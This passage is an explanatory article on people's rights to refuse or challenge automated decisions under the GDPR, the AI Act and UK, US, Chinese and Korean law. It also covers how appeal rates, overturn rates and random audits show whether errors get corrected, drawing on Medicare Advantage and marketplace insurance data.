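# How often people use rights to refuse or challenge algorithmic decisions, and what that means for oversight

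## What rights do people have to refuse or challenge an automated decision?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a course of treatment or a benefit payment. A decision is solely automated if an organisation makes it without meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. European data protection law has had a special rule for such decisions since 1995, and the United Kingdom, China, South Korea and some American states now have their own rules. Most of these rules give the person affected a right to request something, but that person has to make the request. How much the rules protect people therefore depends on how many make requests and what the law lets them request.

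Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website and is refused within a minute. A model used her income and payment history to calculate a score, which fell below the bank's threshold. The law might give her four different rights.

Before the decision, she may be able to opt out of the bank's automated process, which helps only if she knows about it in time. After a refusal, she may have a right to an explanation. An explanation doesn't change the decision by itself, but without one she can't tell whether there is anything to contest, and a vague one is little better than none. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on draft rules in Colorado, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the system recorded four months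 of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement.

She may also have a right to human review, in which a person at the bank reconsiders the decision at her request. This assumes that the reviewer can spot the software's mistakes, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found little evidence for that assumption. And she may be able to appeal, which means bringing a formal challenge inside the bank or before an outside body.

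Outside bodies differ in what they can do for her. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual route in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*. A person complains to the organisation, then to the regulator, and goes to court if necessary, preferably after taking legal advice. The organisation normally has one month to answer the initial request and can take up to two more. But a data protection regulator examines whether the bank handled her data lawfully, not whether she should have had the loan. To challenge the decision itself, she needs a body with power over it, such as a financial ombudsman or, in other fields, a benefits tribunal or an external reviewer of health claims. These bodies are set up under each sector's own law, and they mostly hear challenges to both human and automated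 decisions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies.

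There must be a decision, but the company that computes a score is often not the company that refuses the loan. A 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, established that a score can itself be the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The article applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't cover software that merely advises a human decision-maker. This condition leaves the most room for argument. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that wrote the early guidelines, insisted that human involvement be more than a token review. Courts have decided case by case what counts as solely automated. An Austrian court held that a system for assessing job seekers' prospects was only a support tool. An Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about Ola, a ride-hailing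 company whose software classified certain rides as invalid and imposed deductions or fines on the drivers.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The woman who was refused a loan would therefore pass all three tests, unless somebody at the bank actually considered her case.

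An organisation may still make a solely automated decision about her under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. Only the consent exception gives her something like an opt-out, because she can withhold consent. If the bank relies on the contract exception, she cannot insist that a human make the initial decision.

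When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards do not automatically apply to decisions that a statute authorises. The statute must instead set out suitable safeguards of its own, so a benefit claimant's rights against an agency that automates its decisions can differ considerably from a borrower's rights against a bank. Article 22(4) restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to cases of explicit consent or substantial public interest.

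The right to an explanation comes from Articles 13 to 15 of the regulation, which oblige organisations to disclose that they use automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that this means information about the procedure and principles actually applied. According to Rijo, most people who learn that software decided their case do so by requesting access to their own data.

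### A prohibition, or a right that someone has to use?

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans organisations from making such decisions outside the exceptions, or only lets individuals object to them.

Confusion over whether the law prohibits certain automated decisions or gives people a right to refuse them has a long history. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assesses human behaviour on automated processing, and it also limited administrative and private decisions. These were prohibitions that bound whoever took the decision. The EU took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive at France's insistence, but Article 15 turned it into a right of "every person" not to be subject to certain automated decisions about matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states have some freedom in how they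 write a directive into national law, and their versions differed. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland enacted prohibitions, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy mixed the two approaches. When the GDPR replaced the directive, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council each had a different version of the provision, and the final text stayed close to the 1995 wording.

*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reviews the arguments over whether Article 22(1) prohibits automated decisions or only gives people a right to refuse them. Most scholars and the Working Party read it as a prohibition. Their best argument is based on the exception for people who consent. If Article 22(1) only gave people a right to refuse, anyone content with an automated decision could just not use the right, and the exception would have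 no purpose.

The minority who read Article 22 as a right rather than a prohibition could point to its wording, which speaks of a right in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and to its place in a chapter headed "Rights of the data subject". They could also point out that the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1)", and that it would be odd to require notice of something the same regulation forbids. Thouvenin and colleagues also concluded that the article creates a right, but criticised lawmakers for leaving so basic a question to scholars and courts.

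The Court of Justice then sided with the majority. In the SCHUFA judgment, it described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if no individual has invoked it.

The uptake rate (the share of people entitled to use a right who use it) matters a great deal if Article 22(1) is a right to object, but very little if it is a prohibition. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 solely automated decisions a year, none of which fits an exception, and one person in a hundred uses whatever right the law provides. If Article 22(1) is a right to object, 1,000 people get a human decision and the organisation can lawfully leave the automated decision in place for the other 99,000. If it is a prohibition, all 100,000 decisions are unlawful, and a regulator can impose a fine even if nobody has complained. A prohibition still needs a regulator willing to enforce it,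 as one did when it fined Uber €825 million.

However, the prohibition does not cover decisions that fall under an exception, and an organisation that wants to automate will look for one. If it finds one, the old dispute makes no difference. The bank may lawfully let software refuse the loan, and a human reviews the refusal only if the applicant asks. So even after the SCHUFA judgment, much of the protection Article 22 offers in practice depends on people asking for it.

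### What the EU is changing

The size of that part depends on how easily an organisation can claim an exception, and the law on this may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The draft dropped the "right not to be subject" and allowed a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied.

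EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also saw a departure from the general ban. They may not be right. The words "only where" place a condition on the organisation, and an organisation that fails to meet it breaks the law whether or not anyone objects, as it would under a prohibition.

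EDRi's criticism of another change looks stronger. Under the Commission's draft, automation could count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken the same decision. The bank would no longer have to consider whether it needs software to decide on loans. More decisions would fit the contract exception, so more applicants would have only the safeguards they must request.

The member states have partly resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" to the article's first paragraph. But it seems to have kept the looser contract test, because a recital says that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could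 also take.

That was a working draft. The governments settled their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, and it may differ on these points. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, stresses that none of it is law, because talks can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 stands. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the mandate would make it easier for companies to turn down requests for access to personal data as unfounded or excessive. This could affect explanations.

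Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation makes a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, based on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits. The person can demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a review. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a human made the final decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on each score.

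It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed parts of the Act. KIberblick reports that the new deadlines took effect in July. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on the kinds of high-risk system that Article 86 concerns. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, which suggests that it kept its original date. However, a company could argue that the right applies only to high-risk systems, and that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. No court seems to have addressed the question.

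### Other countries' versions

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Organisations can now take significant decisions by software alone without fitting one of the three exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. The safeguards, in Article 22C, require organisations to inform people about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the details by regulation.

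A British loan applicant can therefore ask for much the same things as a German one. But in Britain the general prohibition no longer covers decisions that don't involve sensitive data, so the two countries' rules differ when nobody asks. People who look up their rights may not learn this, because the ICO's page for the public still describes the old test and its three exceptions, despite carrying a notice that the new Act is in force.

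California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must notify people before using such technology on them, let them opt out, and explain on request how the technology reached its result. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will presumably prefer to offer appeals, because an opt-out requires them to run a second, human process for everyone who declines the automated one, whereas an appeal requires human review only when someone contests an unfavourable decision.

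On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law published an interim draft of the rules implementing the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. Thornhill's comment, on the Contestability site, covers how a person could ask for disclosure, correction of data, and reconsideration. It proposes that reviewers keep records of what they actually considered and have the authority to change a decision. The final rules may not include any of these proposals.

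Chinese and South Korean law both use the word "refuse". Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a significant impact on their rights and interests, and refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means. The article has no list of exceptions like the GDPR's, but it also doesn't specify what the organisation must do after a refusal.

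Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, is more precise. People can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and the organisation must then either refrain from applying the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. They cannot refuse a decision based on consent, a statute or a contract, though they can still ask for an explanation. The right to refuse therefore does not cover the kind of case this section began with, a loan that someone has applied for. The Korean rule is close to the reading of Article 22 that Thouvenin and colleagues defended and the Court of Justice rejected.

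| Law | Who can make a demand | What they can demand | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant, solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception | Human review, a hearing for their own view, a chance to contest | After the decision; consent can be withheld beforehand |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation | After the decision; start date uncertain |
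| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone facing a significant, solely automated decision | Information, human review, a chance to contest | After the decision, since February 2026 |
| California's rules | Consumers, job applicants and workers dealing with a covered business | An opt-out, or in its place an appeal to a human; an explanation | Opt-out before, the rest after; from January 2027 |
| Colorado's Act | People with an adverse outcome | Disclosure, correction of data, reconsideration | After the decision; rules still in draft |
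| China, Article 24 | Anyone significantly affected | An explanation; refusal of a solely automated decision | The article sets no time limit |
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Anyone significantly affected by a fully automated decision | An explanation; refusal, except under consent, statute or contract | After the decision, since March 2024 |

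## How can we tell whether a right to challenge is correcting errors?

When protection depends on people asking for it, the obvious measures are how many people ask and how many of them win, and organisations usually publish these figures. But they don't show how many decisions were wrong to begin with, or how many of the wrong ones were corrected after a challenge, so anyone who defends the right to challenge as a way of correcting errors needs more evidence. People may also value the right for other reasons. In an experiment described in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants cared about a right of appeal roughly as much when a hiring system made many mistakes as when it made fewer.

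The uptake rate is how often people use a right to challenge, and it is called the appeal rate when the right is an appeal. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that are changed wholly or partly in the challenger's favour. An organisation can calculate both from its own files. The error rate is the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong, and the corrected share is the share of those wrong decisions that challenges put right. To calculate these two, someone has to find out which decisions were wrong, including those nobody challenged.

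For refusals of a loan or a benefit, the corrected share is a simple product:

corrected share = (share of wrongly refused people who challenge) × (chance that review reverses a wrong refusal)

Both terms are about the wrongly refused only. The published rates mix them with people whom the organisation was right to refuse.

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. Wrongly refused claimants appeal 20% of the time. Rightly refused claimants appeal 2% of the time, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules or think it worth a try. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals that are appealed and 5% of the right ones.

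| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| Reversals | 1,600 | 90 | 1,690 |

The agency would publish an appeal rate of 3.8% and an overturn rate of about 44% (1,690 out of 3,800). The actual error rate is 10%, and appeals correct 16% of those errors, because 20% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win. That leaves 8,400 errors standing, 8,000 because the person never appealed and 400 because the appeal failed. Review also adds 90 new mistakes by reversing refusals that were right. It would be a mistake to conclude from the published rates that 96% of people accepted their refusal, or that nearly half of all refusals are wrong.

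### The same figures from a good system and a bad one

Now keep the reviewers exactly as they are and change only the number of wrong refusals and who appeals.

| | Good agency | First example | Bad agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals out of 100,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrongly refused who appeal | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Rightly refused who appeal | 1.8% | 2% | 3% |
| Appeal rate | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
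| Overturn rate | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Corrected share | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Errors left standing | 900 | 8,400 | 38,400 |

At each agency, appeals come from 2,000 people who were wrongly refused and 1,800 who were rightly refused, so the published figures are identical. But the bad agency leaves more than forty times as many errors uncorrected as the good one.

This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises because challenged decisions differ from unchallenged ones. Lawyers have argued about it since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein wrote that the disputes people litigate are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes (quoted in Klerman and Lee, 2025). Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. According to Klerman and Lee's review of the debate, *The Selection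 of Disputes at Forty*, the basic point about selection holds under nearly all models of litigation and has plenty of evidence behind it, but most other models do not support the 50% prediction. An overturn rate near one half is therefore not evidence either way about whether a system is healthy.

People appeal for reasons besides being wronged. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property-tax assessments after a reform of the assessor's algorithm and found that appeals and the resulting reductions rose steeply with property value. An owner with more tax at stake has more reason to appeal, whether or not the valuation is wrong. The count of appeals was also incomplete, because the assessor's file leaves out owners who went straight to a separate review board. Each year, about 4% of properties with no appeal to the assessor got a reduction from that board.

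Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Healthcare Dive reported that the share of appealed health claim denials overturned in New York rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. Insurers may have wrongly denied more claims, patients with strong cases may have become more likely to appeal, or reviewers may have become more willing to overturn denials.

### When do the wrongly refused appeal?

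The good agency in the table does well because the people it wronged are the ones who come forward. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explained why this might happen. People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong, and a right of appeal puts that knowledge to use. The appeal body then hears only a fraction of cases, which can cost less than making every first decision more carefully.

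Everyone with a wrong decision appeals, and nobody else does, if the cost of appealing (c) is less than the expected return from appealing a wrong decision (Rc) but more than the expected return from appealing a correct one (Rn). A footnote in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives this condition as Rc > c > Rn.

Suppose the benefit in the invented example is worth $1,000. With an 80% chance of success, a wrongly refused person can expect $800 from an appeal, and a rightly refused person with a 5% chance can expect $50. If appealing costs between $50 and $800, all 10,000 wrongly refused people appeal and no one else does. The corrected share rises to 80%, the most these reviewers can deliver. If appealing costs less than $50, the state can charge a fee to bring the cost into that range. If it costs $900 in time, travel and worry,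 a subsidy of between $100 and $850 has the same effect. Free legal help might also work.

The model holds only if people know whether the decision was wrong and the appeal body is more accurate than whoever decided first. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, call these assumptions "quite reasonable". That may be fair for a trial, where both sides have heard the evidence, but it is doubtful for a loan applicant whose bank gave her a vague reason. Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules*, dropped the assumption that a trial shows the parties the right answer, and found that a three-level court system then eliminates errors only under more restrictive conditions.

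We also can't assume that the appeal body is accurate. *Reviewing Administrative Review* examined nearly four million decisions on US Social Security disability claims from 2010 to 2014. Outcomes depended more on which judge a claimant got than on the strength of the case. A good appeal body should therefore have reversed harsh judges more often than generous ones, but on average the Appeals Council did not distinguish between them. Those judges are human, but a reviewer who cannot spot an unusually harsh judge may be no better at spotting an unusually harsh model.

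The cost of a challenge also has to be high enough to discourage weak cases and low enough to allow good ones, for nearly everyone. A fee that stops a well-advised company from bringing a weak appeal may also stop a sick claimant with a good case.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, raised a subtler objection. If only the wronged appeal, a rational judge will infer this and reverse every appealed decision. Everyone then has a reason to appeal, so appeals no longer separate the wronged from the rest. Shavell had already answered that procedural rules should stop judges from treating an appeal itself as evidence. That seems enough in practice, since reviewers are supposed to look at the file. The conditions about knowledge and cost are much harder to meet.

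The possibility of an appeal can also change how first decisions are made, which makes low uptake even harder to interpret. Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal makes adjudicators decide better, and that few appeals need happen if adjudicators can foresee which decisions would provoke one. Chopard and colleagues showed that decision-makers who fear for their reputation work harder when someone may reverse them, but those who care mainly about the final outcome may put in less effort because the appeal body will catch mistakes. Software has no reputation to lose, so the threat of an appeal can improve its decisions only by influencing the people who commission and maintain it.

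### Putting limits on what is unknown

Without knowing who appeals, an outsider can still work out a range. For now, treat the reviewers as always right.

If no unchallenged refusal was wrong, the invented agency made 1,690 errors, an error rate of 1.7%, and challenges corrected all of them. If unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones, 44% of all 100,000 refusals were wrong, about 44,500, and the 1,690 reversals corrected 3.8% of them. Under this second assumption, the corrected share always equals the appeal rate. The example's true error rate of 10% and corrected share of 16% both lie within the ranges these two assumptions give, but the ranges are very wide.

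Successful appeals give a more reliable minimum for the number of errors than a maximum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, explains why for posts that a platform's software removes. In each successful appeal, the platform concedes that a removal was wrong, so the number of these appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong removals, regardless of who chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform promises that at most 3% of removals will be wrong and removes a million posts, which allows for 30,000 wrong removals. If it reverses 47,000, it has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistakes. If it reverses only 20,000, that doesn't show it met the target, because 20,000 is only a minimum. A platform can also lower the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals, even if it makes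 just as many wrong removals.

The minimum is valid only if the reversals come from the same batch of decisions as the total. Dividing this year's reversals by this year's refusals doesn't work if many of the appeals concern last year's refusals. Agarwal and colleagues also require the reviewer to have had the same evidence and applied the same standard as the first decision. That condition may often fail in benefits and credit, because an applicant can win by sending a payslip that the agency or lender never saw. Whether the refusal was an error then depends on whether it is judged against the evidence on file at the time or the applicant's actual circumstances.

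The higher figure is a working assumption, and it can be too low. It is reasonable when wrongly refused people are at least as likely to appeal as everyone else, but sometimes the fault that causes a wrong decision also prevents the appeal. For example, a system with an old address on file may stop someone's benefit for not answering a letter, then send notice of the decision to the same address. In other cases, no notice is sent. US states sent none in 7% of the cases in which they refused, ended or suspended food aid in fiscal year 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

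### What a random audit adds

An auditor can narrow the range by drawing a random sample from all refusals, challenged or not, and examining each one closely. Suppose the auditor checks 400 of the invented agency's refusals and finds 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%, or between 7,100 and 12,900 wrong refusals. Dividing the 1,690 reversals by those numbers gives a share of wrong refusals corrected of between 13% and 24%, compared with a possible range of 3.8% to 100% before the audit. Checking 400 files is not a large task for an organisation that refuses 100,000 people a year.

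American unemployment insurance has had such an audit for years. States draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims, and investigators review the file, interview people again and collect new information. *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025) reports how often refusals in 2023 were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits on the law and the facts. The rate was 11.26% for refusals over insufficient past earnings, 11.05% for those over how the job ended, and 12.94% for those over other conditions, such as searching for work. These figures do not separate decisions by software from decisions by staff.

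By the time the audit finished, state agencies had resolved 13.10% of the improper refusals over earnings, 2.20% of those over how the job ended, and 10.45% of the rest. These figures include mistakes that agencies fixed on their own initiative and leave out appeals that succeeded later, so they don't measure how many errors were corrected through appeals. They do suggest that most improper refusals were still in place when they were audited.

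An audit also has to separate wrong outcomes from other faults. The Food and Nutrition Service's headline error rate for food aid in fiscal year 2023 was 44.5%, but that includes late or unclear notices and procedural mistakes. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. Treating the headline rate as the share of households wrongly turned away would overstate that share more than twofold.

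Small samples are another limit. In an example report from the U.S. Department of Labor, 128 audited refusals give an improper refusal rate of 11.55%, plus or minus about six percentage points. A sample of that size can show that a state has a problem, but it is too small to compare offices or software versions.

### Random errors, systematic errors and misaligned systems

The example so far has not distinguished between random and systematic errors. A random error is a one-off slip, as when a clerk mistypes an income or a scanner misreads a date. A systematic error is a fault in a rule, model or data source that produces the same kind of wrong decision for many people. Review is much better at catching random errors, because a second person is unlikely to repeat the same slip but may well apply the same faulty rule.

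In another version of the invented agency, 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals come from one bad rule. Reviewers apply the same rule, so on appeal they reverse only 10% of these refusals, compared with 80% of the other 4,000. People appeal as often as before, but challenges now correct 760 errors instead of 1,600, and the share of errors corrected falls from 16% to 7.6%. The overturn rate also falls, from 44% to 22%, so anyone following the published figures would probably think the agency's decisions had improved.

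Georgia's unemployment insurance may be a real case of many errors with one source. O'Rourke reports that 34.81% of the state's refusals over insufficient earnings were improper in 2023, about three times the national rate. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98.29% of the errors in such refusals, although not every error made a refusal improper. When an employer underreports wages or treats staff as independent contractors, the record is wrong for each of them. Normal procedures would not have detected 72.85% of the improper refusals, and the agency had resolved none of them before the audit finished. The audit covered only 146 cases, so these percentages are imprecise. A worker who appeals with her payslips can fix her own claim, but her colleagues' records may not be corrected as a result.

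A system can also produce wrong decisions while working as its designers intended. A system is misaligned when it applies a rule or optimizes for a goal that differs from what the law or its stated purpose requires. Suppose a statute grants a benefit to anyone whose income is low this month, but the software checks last year's income because that figure is easier to get. The software may calculate correctly every time and still refuse people who lost their jobs this year.

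In credit the standard is harder to define, because nobody is entitled to a loan. The lender still has to obey the law, and if it says its model assesses whether applicants can repay, its decisions can be judged against that purpose. A model that instead selects borrowers who will pay the most in late fees is misaligned with that purpose, even if it predicts the fees accurately. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that errors should ideally be measured against the right decision from a social perspective, and suggests approximating that decision by reviewing a sample of cases more intensively.

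Even intensive review can't easily show whether refusing a loan was a mistake, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker also saw information that nobody recorded, similar to the range for the invented agency. A lender could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse, if it were willing to bear the losses.

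A benefits agency's decisions, by contrast, can be checked, because an auditor can look up what the claimant earned this month, but the auditor has to make that check. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, the reviewers and the auditors share a misreading of the policy, reversals will be few and the audit results will also look good. In the income example, the reviewer would confirm that last year's income was too high, and the auditor would confirm that the reviewer had followed the manual. One of them would have to read the statute to find the error.

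## How often do people appeal when health coverage is refused?

American health insurance has both figures on appeals and a random audit of refusals, so each can be checked against the other. Most of the figures concern prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor or hospital requests a treatment or service, such as a scan or a stay in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides whether the patient needs it and whether the plan covers it. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without, pay for the treatment or appeal. Doctors and hospitals can appeal too, so the figures don't only count challenges by patients.

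The main data series covers Medicare Advantage. These private plans now serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Almost all members need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones.

### Where software comes in

Software can approve a simple request without anyone reading it, and it can also influence a refusal that a doctor signs. Some programs predict how much care a patient will need, and others match a hospital's bill to an approval already on file. In January 2026, the government also began testing AI in prior authorization for a few services in six states under traditional Medicare, which it runs itself.

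Refusals on medical grounds normally involve a doctor. Medicare requires each insurer to have a medical director responsible for the clinical accuracy of these decisions, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the federal health department's Office of Inspector General. Formally, then, few medical refusals are solely automated, but the published data don't show whether the doctor's involvement is meaningful.

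Insurers report only totals for each Medicare contract, with no breakdown by type of service or by whether software was involved. Every figure below therefore includes refusals with and without software influence. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, is piloting a more detailed collection this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The added detail covers plans and services, however, so it may still not show where software was involved.

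### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 52.8 million decisions in 2024. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. That success rate has been above 80% every year since 2019.

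Multiplying these figures gives about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals after an appeal, and about 3.7 million refusals stood.

The figures count requests, and members make an average of 1.7 a year, so 11.5% isn't exactly the share of people who used their right to appeal. The figures also include partial outcomes. If an insurer approves ten of fourteen therapy sessions, the request counts as refused, and if it later approves two more, the appeal presumably counts as partly successful.

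Without an audit, readers can learn little from these numbers about how many refusals were wrong. The share could be about 9% or about 81%, depending on which of the two assumptions from the earlier example of the invented agency is used.

Appeal rates and outcomes differ widely between insurers. Patients and providers appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. At Kaiser, 51% of appeals succeeded. Centene had the highest success rate, at 95.5%, and also refused an unusually large share of requests. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may know in advance what it will approve.

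Refusal rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth and Elevance each issued about 13 refusals per hundred members, yet UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%. The rates differ because Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. An insurer can lower its refusal rate by requiring prior authorization for routine treatments that it nearly always approves.

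Traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of its refusals, and only 28.7% of the appeals succeeded. These overall rates depend on the mix of services. For certain medical equipment, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of the appeals, while for non-emergency ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%.

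### Marketplace claims and the 2025 figures

People who buy their own insurance on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appear to appeal far less. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, 19% of the total. People appealed at least 262,982 of these, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals they reconsidered. (The published counts give 63%, probably because the government withholds very small numbers.)

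These claims are bills for treatment that a patient has already received. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing them concerned medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and 36% were listed as "other". If a provider files a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, the old claim still counts as refused even when the insurer pays the new one. Many of the 85 million refusals may therefore have given nobody a reason to appeal, and the data don't include a separate appeal rate for medical refusals.

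A patient who loses an appeal to a marketplace insurer may be able to take some kinds of claim to an independent reviewer. Among insurers that reported at least ten such cases, patients did this with 4% of the refusals upheld on internal appeal, or at least 5,881 claims.

The newest figures are prior authorization statistics for 2025, which a rule required insurers to publish on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large insurers. Insurers overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace. The marketplace figure covers requests made before treatment, so it can't be compared with the 2024 figure, which covers bills.

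The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 80.7% and, a year later, 67% also aren't comparable, so they don't show that the rate fell. The older figure pools appeals from all insurers and includes urgent requests, while the newer one covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF weighted those insurers' percentages by enrolment because they didn't have to publish the number of appeals.

Weighting alone can change the overturn rate substantially. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 900 appeals and reverses 90% of the refusals, while the other receives 100 and reverses 40%. Pooling the appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, but weighting by membership gives 65%. Something like this probably happened in the real data. Kaiser reversed 40% of appealed refusals in 2025, and its members had hardly appealed the year before. Kaiser would count for little in a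 pooled figure and for much more in one weighted by membership.

### Nursing facilities and naviHealth

National totals don't show the large differences between services. In June 2026 the inspector general published two studies of hospital patients who need further care elsewhere. The studies cover requests for this care made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which have about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

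The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing or therapy after an illness or operation. Insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals.

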